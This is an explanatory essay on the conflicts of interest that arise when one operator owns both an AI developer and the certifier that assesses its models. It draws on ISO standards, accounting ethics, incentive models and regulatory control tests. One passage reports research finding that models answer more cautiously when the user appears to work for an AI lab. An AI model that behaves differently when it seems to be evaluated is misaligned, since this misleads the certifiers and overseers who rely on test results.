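# Conflicts of interest when one operator controls both an AI developer and its safety certifier

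## What a certifier does and what common control changes

A certifier decides whether a product meets stated requirements and issues a certificate if it does. A developer builds and sells the product. The two are under common control when one person, company or investor, called the operator, can direct both. This creates a conflict of interest because the operator gains when the certifier approves the product, but the certifier ought to judge it on behalf of other people. Most of the rules on such conflicts, and nearly all the evidence, come from product certification and financial auditing, since no certifier of AI systems has a comparable history.

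Suppose one operator owns both an AI developer and a certifier. The certifier assesses the developer's newest model and sells the same service to two rival developers. To pass, each model must give usable help in at most one in a thousand attempts to trick it into helping with a cyberattack (the figure is invented). Large customers insist on the certificate, so the operator stands to gain a good deal of money if its own developer's model passes or a rival's fails.

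### From requirement to certificate

Specialists call the whole activity conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary standard for the field, defines it as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the steps as a chain.

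The chain starts with the requirement, which Carnahan and Phelps prefer to base on performance rather than design. Requiring a water pipe to withstand a given pressure lets the maker choose the material, whereas requiring copper of a given gauge rules out steel even where it would do as well. They also warn that a standard can miss its purpose by covering too little. An electrical safety standard for coffee pots that deals only with the cord leaves out the heating element, which can also be dangerous, however carefully a laboratory tests the cord.

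Next, somebody has to gather evidence through testing, inspection or auditing, which produce reports but not a certificate. Testing measures one or more characteristics by a set procedure. In the example, the certifier sends the model many trick requests and counts the usable answers. Inspection means examining the thing itself, often with more room for professional judgment, as when an expert looks over the filters the developer has placed around the model. In an audit, the auditor goes through records and other information to determine how far a product or organisation meets requirements, for instance whether the developer investigates each report of misuse.

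Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must review the evidence, including whether the tests were suitable and sufficient, and decide whether it shows that the model meets the requirement. Every certificate has a scope, which is the range of products and characteristics it covers. ISO notes that a certificate carries no legal guarantee of its own.

Surveillance follows certification, at least in schemes that need continuing assurance. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, requires private certifiers of radio transmitters to take samples from suppliers or the market, recheck them, and report each year on their findings and how they handled failures. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), the standard for product certifiers, also covers changes that affect certification and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. These later steps probably matter more for AI than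 for household appliances, since a developer can alter a model after it has been certified.

AI researchers more often speak of evaluation. An evaluator tests or otherwise assesses a system and reports the findings, often without a pass mark or certificate. Usage is loose. For example, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" to cover evaluations, inspections and monitoring. An audit in ISO's sense needs requirements defined beforehand, so some of what is called AI auditing is closer to exploratory testing.

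### First, second and third parties

How much a test result counts depends on who runs the test. In a first-party assessment, the maker assesses its own product. In a second-party assessment, the buyer or someone else with a user's interest does so, such as a consumer group or a government purchasing office. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. When a maker attests that its own product conforms, ISO calls the statement a declaration, and it reserves the word "certification" for third parties. The table of roles in StandardsPortal's *conformity assessment approaches* likewise shows that makers and buyers may test but not certify.

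Carnahan and Phelps think a declaration is enough where a faulty product would do little harm, or where the law punishes false claims and bad products can be removed from the market. Where more is at stake, authorities tend to ask for an outside assessment. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, requires independent testing of children's products and can also use penalties and recalls.

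Under common control, the certifier may not count as a third party. ISO's first parties include a product's owners and investors, as well as outside bodies that act on the provider's behalf and under its control. On that reading, the certifier in the example makes a first-party assessment of its sister company's model, and its certificate is a declaration. The operator might reply that the certifier acts on its own behalf and takes no instructions. Whether that reply holds depends largely on what counts as control.

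The problem is different for the two rivals. Neither controls the certifier, so it is independent of them in ISO's sense of being free from another's control or authority. But ISO defines impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome, and explains it as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A certifier whose owner competes with its clients can therefore be independent of those clients and still lack impartiality.

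### Who checks the certifier

Accreditation is meant to help buyers who cannot judge a product and so can hardly judge its certifier. An accreditor examines whether a certifier is competent and impartial and, if so, formally recognizes it. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditors, describes accreditation as the last level of control in the chain. The accreditor looks at the certifier's staff, procedures and results rather than retesting the product, so in the example it could do its whole job without trying to trick any model.

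The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) provides for one not-for-profit national accreditor in each member state. The accreditor must monitor the certifiers it has accredited, and restrict, suspend or withdraw a certifier's accreditation if it loses its competence or seriously breaches its obligations. The accreditor may not own shares in a certifier or have any other financial or managerial interest in one. EU law therefore forbids an accreditor from having the kind of tie to a certifier that an operator has with its own. These are the rules as adopted in 2008. A revision was under discussion in November 2025, and European Accreditation's *EA position on the revision of Regulation 765* (2025) calls for keeping the regulation's broad scope and a single accreditor per state.

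Elsewhere a government agency may do much of this work itself. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises private laboratories that certify workplace products, holds them to ISO's standards and its own policies, and audits them.

Accreditors, at the top of the chain, attest to their own compliance with a further ISO standard, which Carnahan and Phelps class as a first-party attestation. Their peers also assess them. According to *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, by the US accreditor ANAB, since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has managed the arrangements by which accreditors around the world recognise one another's work. Many certifiers can operate without accreditation, which leaves outsiders with little more than the certifier's word that it is competent.

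### Who relies on a certificate

ISO's standard for product certifiers lists the parties with an interest in certification: the certifier's clients, those clients' customers, government authorities, non-governmental organisations, and consumers and the public. The client usually pays for the certificate, but it is worth buying only because the other parties trust it. For an AI model, those parties would include companies that build the model into their own products, insurers that cover those companies' losses, and regulators that accept a certificate in place of their own inspection. They would also include people who have never dealt with the developer but whose hospital or bank might suffer a cyberattack involving the model.

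Few people who rely on a certificate could check the product themselves. An older NIST primer notes that a buyer cannot tell by looking at an ordinary manufactured part whether it meets a requirement. Checking an AI model is harder. Stein and colleagues, who compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, single out the cost of verifying a firm's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves, as in aviation, where both were high and the possible harm to third parties was large and highly uncertain. For radio devices, they supervised private auditors who collected and judged the evidence. The study describes who audits and does not measure whether the audits work.

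An AI developer's customers can query its model, but the developer keeps the model's numerical parameters, internal test results and incident reports. Even access to these may not be enough for an auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none.

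No accredited certifier for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, had established itself by early December 2026. Evaluators working under agreements with the developers do most of the outside assessment, and Krywko found no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies joined President Trump at the end of September in signing a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

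Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has a stake in the answer. Desai also mentions the AIUC-1 certificate, which involves quarterly technical testing of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. This is a certification of sorts, but it covers agents rather than frontier models as such.

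The lack of a certifier is unsurprising. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked experts in fields from aerospace to bioethics about their certification schemes. It reports in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, after standards and methods of assessment. There are many ideas for filling the gap, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) summarizes state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans in the United States.

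### Five points of influence

An operator can change the result without falsifying anything. It can influence how the criteria are written, which tests are chosen, staffing and pay, the decision, and publication and withdrawal. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence, and the criteria, tests and decision fit into these stages. Staffing and publication are more a part of running the certifier as a business, where an owner ordinarily has the most say.

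A certifier can write the criteria it applies, because ISO's vocabulary allows it to own the certification scheme. The operator in the example could have the limit set at one usable answer in a thousand because its own developer already achieves that. It could leave out a danger that its developer handles badly, as with the coffee pot's heating element. It could also replace a performance requirement with a design requirement, such as the particular filter its developer uses. A rival with an equally safe model would then fail if it used a different method.

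A certifier can favour a developer through its choice of tests, even if it reports the results truthfully. Suppose the developer's model gives usable help once in 500 attempts on average, twice the permitted rate, and that the attempts are independent. If the certifier makes 200 attempts, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.998^200, about 67%. With 2,000 attempts, it is 0.998^2000, about 2%. An operator who wanted to favour the developer would only need to arrange a short test for its model and long tests for rivals' models.

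A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be testing it. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. A tester who appears to be a lab employee may therefore get more cautious answers than the public will.

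The operator can also influence the certifier more slowly, through staffing and pay. Chiodo argues that an audit team must mirror the development team role for role, and that it cannot audit the work of a role it lacks. If that is right, the operator could keep the certifier from auditing the developer's training data by never paying for a specialist in it. Bonuses tied to the whole group's profits would give every assessor a reason to hope for a pass, even if nobody issued an instruction.

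A borderline result gives the operator a chance to influence the certification decision. Suppose the certifier finds three usable answers in 2,000 attempts. That is above the permitted rate, but a model exactly at the limit would produce three or more about a third of the time, so a reviewer could defensibly pass the model, fail it or ask for further tests. A comment from the operator might determine which the reviewer chooses. The EU regulation requires accreditors to have different people assess and decide, and a certifier could adopt the same rule. This would guard against assessors who are attached to their own findings, but it would do much less to protect against an operator to whom both the assessor and the decision-maker answer.

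The certifier's last tasks are publishing results and withdrawing certificates. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broad endorsement, and the operator can influence how prominently the certifier states that scope. It can also influence whether a failed assessment becomes public or the developer quietly applies again. If a new method of attack is later found to work against all three models, the certifier has to decide whose certificate to suspend and when. If it suspends the rivals' certificates immediately but studies the developer's case for another two weeks, an outsider would find it very hard to show that the delay was unnecessary.

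## Why common control is a conflict of interest

An outsider who cannot show that a delay was unnecessary will find it even harder to show that the operator caused it. Establishing a conflict of interest does not require such proof, because the conflict lies in the position of whoever is judging. Someone can have a conflict of interest even if every judgment they have made so far has been sound.

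### What the term means

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the usual definition of a conflict of interest in 1993, writing about medicine. He defined it as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as financial gain (quoted in Spevick 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). A committee of the US Institute of Medicine revised the definition in 2009. Its version, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of such influence, on actions as well as judgments. Because the revised definition requires only a risk, a conflict can exist even where the influence has never occurred.

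In the running example, the primary interest is a correct answer on whether the model meets the requirement. The certifier owes that answer to customers, insurers and the public. The secondary interest is the operator's profit. Wanting a model to sell is not wrong, and the committee considers most secondary interests legitimate as long as they do not outweigh the primary one in a professional decision. It also says that "undue" is a matter of judgment with no numerical meaning, so institutions have to spell out in their policies which situations count.

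A conflict of interest is different from bias, which is a lean in the judgment itself, and from corruption, which is deliberately trading a favourable judgment for some benefit. An assessor whose bonus depends on the whole group's profits has a conflict of interest. The assessor becomes biased if they begin to read ambiguous answers as harmless, perhaps without noticing, and corrupt if they agree to pass a failing model in return for a promotion. The committee would treat corruption as misconduct, under quite different procedures. Capture usually means that an overseer has come to serve the party it oversees, but economists of certification often use the word more narrowly. In Strausz's 2004 working paper, *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, a captured certifier is one that takes bribes to certify quality.

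A certifier can also face hard choices that are not conflicts of interest. If it discovers a new method of attack, it may owe its client confidentiality and owe the public a warning. The committee would call this a conflict of obligation because both duties are primary, and a wholly independent certifier would face it too.

The committee rejects the distinction some policies draw between actual and perceived conflicts, because people who identify a conflict almost never have enough information to assess the motives behind a decision. On this view, an operator does not rebut a charge of conflict of interest by saying "I have never interfered."

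### Five threats to objectivity

Accountants have described in more detail how this kind of influence arises. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes a code of ethics that more than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to. The code sorts threats to an accountant's objectivity and other duties into five categories, which apply to AI certifiers with little adjustment even though they weren't written for them.

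A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest may improperly influence an accountant's judgment. Under common control, this threat can affect every level of the certifier, from the operator who owns it to an assessor with shares in the group. Shares are a problem even among outside evaluators. Policy researchers Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some assessors come from AI companies and usually cannot sell their equity for some time.

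Self-review occurs when reviewers rely on their own or their organisation's earlier work without judging it properly. If the group's security team helped design the filters around the developer's model and then moved to the certifier, it would be testing its own filters.

Shared tools can cause a similar failure without any motive. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply a model from reliability engineering to auditors who use the same AI components as the system they audit. Suppose the certifier grades answers with the developer's model, this shared model makes both miss the same 20% of faults, and each independently misses 10% of the rest. Then both miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1², or 20.8%, of faults. Adding more graders built on the same model can never bring the figure below 20%. A separate certifier might choose the same tools, but one in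 the same group as the developer probably gets them free.

A familiarity threat arises when a long or close relationship makes an accountant too sympathetic to a client or too accepting of its work. An ordinary certifier may rotate its staff or lose the client, and either can end such a relationship. But a developer and certifier under one operator stay connected for as long as the operator chooses, and their employees may hope to move from one company to the other.

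In the code, an advocacy threat is the risk that an accountant will promote a client's or employer's position so strongly that the accountant's objectivity suffers. The operator could create this threat by asking the certifier's director to reassure investors about the new model while the certifier is still testing it. The director would then find it awkward to fail the model a month later.

Finally, intimidation covers actual or perceived pressure. The operator's power to dismiss the director or cut the testing budget can therefore count as intimidation even if the operator never threatens to use it.

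To decide whether a threat is acceptable, accountants must ask what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude from the facts. If the threat is too great, IESBA gives them a choice between removing its cause, applying safeguards and declining the work, and accepts that declining is sometimes the only option. The certifier in the example cannot remove the cause, because only the operator can sell either company. It could refuse to assess its sister company's model, which would deal with most of the threats above, but it would still be assessing that company's competitors.

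### When the client pays

Certifiers without an owner in the industry also have a conflict of interest, because their clients usually pay them. Several American proposals for AI would create this conflict. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under such schemes developers would typically select and pay their certifiers.

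Making the fee independent of the result does not solve this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a large group of AI policy researchers and evaluators, points out that an auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings. Evaluators of frontier models may also soften their conclusions for fear of losing access to the next model.

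Paying the certifier already creates a conflict of interest, but common control can make it worse, in part because the operator has more money at stake. A certifier that offends a paying client loses the profit on that client's work. According to Brundage and colleagues, other professions typically treat it as a warning sign when a firm gets 10% or 15% of its annual fees from one client, and a certifier with many clients can stay below that level. An operator that controls both companies has an interest in the developer's entire gain from selling the model, which may be many times the certifier's income.

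An operator that controls the certifier also has powers that an ordinary client lacks. A dissatisfied client can take its business elsewhere, but the operator can appoint the certifier's director, set the assessors' pay, ask to see the file on a competitor and prevent the certifier from resigning.

The Institute of Medicine committee has a set of questions for comparing the severity of conflicts. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, the relationship is long and close, and the professional has wide discretion. The harm is worse when the primary interest matters more, the consequences spread further, and the professional is less accountable. Compared with separate control, common control makes the secondary interest more valuable and the relationship closer. Discretion and consequences are about the same, since the certifier would be judging the same product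 by the same methods. Accountability may be worse if complaints about the certifier go to the operator.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3, which produces a similar order. Self-review scores 0, a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, a separate organisation that the audited firm pays scores 2, and an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays scores 3. A sister company is not on the scale but seems closer to 1 than to 2. The grades are based on reasoning about incentives, not on measured error rates, and a small certifier with a single client might be almost as dependent as a subsidiary.

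### When one operator is laxer than two firms

A simple model makes the comparison more exact. This illustrative model uses invented numbers and assumes that the developer cannot make side payments to the certifier. A product fails the requirement, and both the developer and the certifier know it. If the certifier passes it anyway, the developer earns P and the certifier gains V, the profit on later work that the developer would otherwise take to a competing certifier. If the false pass is discovered, which happens with probability q, it costs the certifier R in lost business and the developer L in lost sales, fines and damages. Everyone cares only about expected money.

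If the firms are separate, both must agree to a false certificate. The developer wants it only if P exceeds qL, and the certifier grants it only if V exceeds qR, so q must be below both P/L and V/R. A single operator collects P and bears both losses. V drops out because the operator's developer would not take its business elsewhere. The operator therefore passes the product only if P exceeds q(R + L), so q must be below P/(R + L).

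The table takes V = 1, R = 20 and P = 10, with two values for the developer's loss.

| The product passes if q is below | L = 50 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a separate developer, P/L | 20% | 5% |
| Limit for a separate certifier, V/R | 5% | 5% |
| Result with separate firms | 5% | 5% |
| Result with a single operator, P/(R + L) | 14.3% | 4.5% |

With L = 50, a separate certifier refuses the product whenever the chance of exposure is 5% or more, while a single operator passes it until the chance reaches 14.3%. The certifier's own loss is 20 in both cases, but a separate certifier gains only 1 from passing the product, while the operator also counts the developer's gain of 10.

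With L = 200, common control is slightly stricter, because the operator has so much to lose through its developer. In general, the single operator is laxer when P/V is greater than 1 + L/R. With these numbers, the two arrangements are equally strict at L = 180, so common control is safer only if the developer stands to lose more than 18 times what it would gain. That condition is demanding, but a large company with a valuable name might meet it for a product that brings in modest sales.

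Holding q fixed in the calculation favors the operator, because an operator that controls both sets of records may be able to make exposure less likely. Suppose that L = 200 and the chance of exposure is 8% when the firms are separate but 4% under common control. The separate certifier would then refuse the product, while the supposedly stricter operator would pass it.

Side payments narrow the gap by making a separate certifier more lenient. In Strausz's model, the certifier can offer a producer a false certificate in return for a bribe b, which is worth λb to the certifier, where λ is at most 1. A needless consulting contract, for example, is worth less to the certifier than it costs the producer. In the illustrative model, the developer will pay at most P − qL, so with λ added, the certifier passes the product if V + λ(P − qL) exceeds qR. With L = 50, the limit rises from 5% without bribes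 to 8% if λ is 0.1 and to 13.3% if λ is 0.5. Separation therefore protects people only to the extent that bribery is difficult.

Strausz gives λ = 1 as the case in which the producer is also the certifier. The example is Sony Pictures, which was fined $325,000 in 2002 for inventing favourable reviews of its films and attributing them to a real newspaper. Strausz notes that the offence was claiming the reviews were independent, not praising its own films.

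### The argument and its critics

The argument against common control can be put as four premises:

1. The operator gains, on balance, from certifying some products that ought to fail.
2. The operator can turn this interest into influence over the certifier's judgment.
3. The certifier's concern for its reputation does not cancel that influence.
4. Common control gives the certifier no useful knowledge that a separate certifier could not have.

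If these premises are true, and the people who rely on certificates can rarely check them, a certificate from the operator's own certifier deserves less trust than the same certificate from a separate certifier, though each premise has serious critics.

**Liability makes the operator careful.** An operator that must pay for the damage has a good reason to keep bad products off the market, and the column for L = 200 supports this. *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market* (Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston) offers some theoretical support too. It models organisations whose statements convince nobody until a certifier approves them, and finds that making the organisations liable for misstatements strongly deters misstatements and increases trust. Making the certifiers more liable can reduce trust if clients have to buy certification whatever it costs. This suggests that holding the developer liable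 matters more than holding the certifier liable, and under common control the developer's liability reaches the operator.

But L is what the operator expects to lose, which may be much less than the harm. If a model causes damage of 200 but the developer is a limited company worth 50, its owner loses 50, and the limit goes back up to 14.3%. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may also be unable to trace it to a particular model. So liability can make the first premise false for a rich operator whose failures are easy to trace, but it has much less effect on a start-up that will either dominate its market or go bankrupt.

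Calling common control a conflict of interest implies nothing about the character of the certifier's staff, many of whom would resign rather than sign a false report. The Institute of Medicine committee made the same point in response to doctors who argued that honest professionals resist pressure. The committee also cites research suggesting that even small gifts may influence people without their knowing it. It adds that outsiders cannot reliably find out what motivated a decision, and that a thorough attempt would be intrusive and slow.

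Common control can bias certification even if every assessor is honest and nobody forges results. Honest experts disagree over borderline results, such as the three usable answers in 2,000 attempts, so an operator who promotes the more lenient reviewers gets more favourable decisions without pressuring anyone.

The standard defence of private certification is that reputation disciplines the certifier. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, summarises the theory as it developed for financial markets. It holds that auditors and similar gatekeepers usually have less to gain from misconduct than their clients and more to lose, because one scandal can destroy a reputation built with many clients. *Intermediaries Revisited*, an article on certification markets, criticises legal scholars for usually asserting this and seldom studying how such markets actually work, except in the case of credit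 rating agencies.

Strausz works out when the theory holds. In each period a new producer knows the quality of its product and buyers do not. A certifier can reveal the quality for a fee or sell a false certificate, and buyers who catch it lying once never trust it again. Honesty is more profitable if the certifier gives enough weight to future income. When testing costs nothing and the fee is the most favourable to honesty, the certifier must give next period's income at least λ/(λ + 0.17) of the weight it gives this period's, which is about 37% if λ is 0.1 and 85% if λ is 1. A certifier that is also the producer must therefore be far more patient to stay honest. Strausz's producers leave the market after one sale and so never bear anything like L, which makes self-certification look somewhat worse than it would be for a developer that stays in the market.

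Strausz also explains why outside certifiers exist. A certifier with many clients risks losing the future income from all of them but can profit from cheating on only one at a time. Each client alone would have less to lose, so the certifier can sustain a reputation that its clients could not. Common control may damage this mechanism, because competitors have reason to avoid a certifier that belongs to a rival. If they leave and R falls from 20 to 5, with L = 50, the operator's limit rises from 14.3% to 18.2%.

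Reputation can also fail to keep gatekeepers honest when they are separate from the firms they check. Langenbucher says this can happen when the market cannot observe a gatekeeper's failures, when one client's fees outweigh the gatekeeper's wider reputation, or when the gatekeeper is near its end and has little future to protect. Strausz warns that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which separated auditing from consulting in the United States, may have made cheating more attractive by reducing the future profits of honest auditors. Independence may therefore do little good if the certifier earns very little. Still, the usual case for reputation assumes that the certifier has little to gain from any one client's misconduct, and that assumption fails under common control.

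**Insiders know most.** This objection is stronger than the others, at least for now. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI use public information and public products, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the rest. A certifier under the same operator could get training records and engineers' time without negotiating for them. There is also an economic argument for relying on the better-informed party. *Certification in Concentrated Markets* (Stahl and Strausz, 2012) concludes that the seller rather than the buyer should initiate certification, because asking for a certificate signals quality. But that conclusion is about who should request a certificate from a third party, and a seller can do that without controlling the certifier's decision.

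A certifier does not need to share an owner with the developer to get access to its models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, governance records and other confidential material, if necessary by letting part of the team work on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They consider a company's internal audit unit, on its own, too dependent to provide credible assurance. An outside certifier could still use the unit's findings as evidence. The fourth premise is therefore sound as a claim about what is possible, but weaker as a description of 2026, when an insider may well know of a flaw that outsiders lack the access to find. That knowledge may not improve the certificate, because an insider could also use it to leave out the test that would reveal the flaw.

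### The conflict over rivals

The certifier in the example also assesses two rival developers. The operator has an interest in the certifier being too strict with them, as well as too lenient with the operator's own developer.

A separate certifier has no reason to fail a sound product, since it would lose a client and gain nothing. The operator's certifier may have a reason when the product is a rival's, and the illustrative model can be adapted to show this. Suppose that a rival's sound product would take sales worth 3 from the operator's developer. Failing it costs the certifier V = 1 in later work and, if the truth comes out (with probability q), another R = 20. The operator then gains from the false failure if 3 exceeds 1 + 20q, which means q is below 10%.

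Wrongly failing a rival's safe model is also probably less likely to be exposed than wrongly passing a dangerous one. If a dangerous model passes, it may cause an accident, and people will ask who certified it. But if customers insist on the certificate, a safe model that fails stays off the market and never builds the record that would prove the certifier wrong. People can also mistake the certifier's harshness for rigour. The direct harm is to competition, but safety also suffers if the rival's model was the better one.

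Rivals must also give the certifier confidential information. A proper assessment may cover the weaknesses a developer has found in its own model, how it trained the model and when it plans to release it, all of which a competitor would like to know. IESBA forbids accountants from using a client's confidential information to benefit their firm, their employer or a third party. A certifier could adopt the same rule, but rivals would find it hard to detect a breach. If the operator's developer fixed a weakness soon after the certifier found the same one in a rival's model, the rival could not easily tell whether the developer had found the problem on its own.

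Rivals' suspicion that the operator will misuse their confidential information does damage even if nobody misuses it. IESBA justifies confidentiality by saying that it encourages clients to share information freely. Rivals who distrust the operator will share as little as they can, which will make the assessments of their models worse. The certifier might then know its sister company's model thoroughly and the others only superficially, and it could truthfully report that it was less sure about the others.

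The certifier's power to set criteria matters most under common control, because a criterion applies to everybody and can look neutral even when it favors the operator's own developer. For example, a rule that requires that developer's type of filter would fail an equally safe rival that uses another type. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* recommends that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter be separate entities. Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes legislation along these lines, so it is not impartial, but the filter example supports its recommendation.

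The operator can also favour its own developer by choosing how much a certificate reveals. Suppose its developer's model gives usable help in 9 of every 10,000 attempts, and a rival's model in 1 of every 10,000. If the pass mark is 10 in 10,000, both models get the same certificate, and the rival cannot use it to show that its model is nine times safer. Publishing the scores would reveal the difference.

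A coarse certificate does not prove favouritism, however. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri 1999) shows that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade. This holds even if the certifier and the producers have no common owner. Coarse grades may even be desirable. *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner 2013) finds that they can keep a certifier honest, because a producer will pay less for a false certificate if certificates differ less in value. An operator who wants to hide a rival's advantage could therefore use this argument to defend coarse grades.

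Rival developers would be safer if they could use another certifier, and Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But in Strausz's model, honesty is easier to sustain when one certifier does all the work, and price competition tends to leave only one in the market. If that happened with AI, and a developer owned the remaining certifier, other developers would have to get their certificates from a rival's company or go without.

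## What counts as control

An operator plainly controls a certifier if it owns all the certifier's shares. But it can also direct a certifier through a minority stake, a right to appoint directors, a large grant or a contract, and a rule against common control covers these arrangements only if its test of control includes them. Standards for product certifiers, audit regulation, credit rating law and consumer product law each have their own test, and the same arrangement can count as control under one but not another.

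Regulators and standards bodies wrote these tests for other industries, although AEF-1, a standard for third-party AI evaluators, has its own control clause. Applying the other tests to AI means treating the developer as the manufacturer, audited company or rated company, and the certifier as the laboratory, auditor or rating agency.

### Organizational control under ISO/IEC 17065

ISO/IEC 17065, the ISO standard for product certifiers, forbids a certifier to design or make the products it certifies. The ban extends to the rest of the certifier's legal entity and to entities under its "organizational control". IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014), a form for checking certifiers of electrical equipment against the standard, reproduces the definition. Any one of these is enough:

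- The certifier owns all or most of the other entity.
- The certifier has "majority participation" on the other entity's board.
- The certifier has "a documented authority" over another company in its corporate network, where ownership or board control links the members.

In each case, the certifier has the control. The ban therefore covers a developer bought by a certifier. It doesn't cover a developer that buys a certifier, provided the certifier remains a separate company, or a developer whose parent also owns the certifier. The documented authority would matter only if the parent had given its certifier power over its developer, which seems unlikely. An operator whose certifier is a department of the developer could apparently escape the ban by incorporating the department as a separate company.

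ISO's rules are looser for a certifier's parent and sister companies. A certifier must continually identify risks to its impartiality, including those from ownership, governance, shared resources, finances and contracts, and be able to show how it removes or minimises them. ISO says such a relationship does not necessarily create a risk. If a related company makes the certified product, the two companies must keep their managers and decision-makers separate, but the certification is still allowed.

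Malaysia's national accreditor, Standards Malaysia, reads the same clause more broadly. Its policy *Relationship between Certification Bodies and Consultancy* (2020) applies the clause to any "related body", meaning one whose link to the certifier gives it a vested interest in the assessment or a potential ability to influence it. The link can be common ownership or directors, a contract, a shared name, an informal understanding or something else. A sister company would normally qualify, though the policy allows an exception where the certifier's legal structure fully protects it from the other body's influence.

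### The SEC's rule for auditors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines auditor independence in rule 2-01 of its *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. Under the rule's general standard, which has no threshold, auditors are not independent if they are not "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment", or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they are not. The Center for Audit Quality (2021), an American auditing organisation, points out that this standard applies even to relationships that no specific prohibition covers.

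An auditor must also be independent of a client's affiliates, which include any company that controls the client or that the client controls. SEC staff guidance uses another rule's definition of control, which is the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, by contract or otherwise. A company under common control with the client is an affiliate only if it and the client are "each material to the controlling entity", which roughly means that both are significant to whoever controls them.

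The materiality condition dates from the amendments in the SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020). Before then, the definition covered every entity under common control with the client. The law firm Vedder Price calls the replacement a "dual materiality standard" in its summary, *SEC Eases Auditor Independence Rules*.

Suppose an outside certifier assesses a conglomerate's AI developer and also sells consulting to the conglomerate's shipping company. The old definition would have counted the shipping company as part of the client, but the new one does so only if both it and the developer are material to the conglomerate. If the developer is a very small part of the group, none of its sister companies count on this ground, and the conglomerate could reward the certifier through any of them, subject only to the general standard.

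The clause on common control determines which of the client's affiliates the auditor must be independent of. A different definition, that of "accounting firm", prevents an auditor and its client from having the same owner. The SEC includes a firm's parents, subsidiaries and associated entities in that term, and forbids the firm to invest directly in a client. Under equivalent rules, if an operator owned both a certifier and a developer, any shares the operator held in the developer would count as the certifier's own investment.

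For individuals, the limit depends on their role. People who work on an audit or supervise it, and their spouses and dependants, may not hold any direct investment in the client. Other partners, shareholders and professional employees of the audit firm can cause a breach if they report owning more than 5% of the client's shares. The client may not invest directly in the audit firm, and none of the client's officers or directors may own more than 5% of the firm.

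### The EU's 5% and 10% limits

*Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* added shareholding limits to the rules for credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. An agency may not issue a new rating of a company if someone with at least 10% of the agency's capital or votes also holds at least 10% of that company or sits on its board, or if the company itself holds 10% of the agency. If a rating already exists, the agency must disclose the tie immediately and assess whether to re-rate the company or withdraw the rating.

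At 5%, an agency must disclose that an existing rating may be affected, but the shareholding does not bar a new one. Both limits cover indirect shareholders the agency knows or should know about, because owners could otherwise easily avoid the rules. Holdings through diversified funds, such as pension funds, do not count unless they give the investor significant influence over the fund.

A shareholder or member of the agency with a smaller stake still counts if they are "otherwise in a position to exercise significant influence" on its business. This test applies only to influence over the agency, not to influence over the rated company. An investor who dominates the agency but holds 9% of the rated company, with no seat on its board, therefore triggers disclosure but not a ban.

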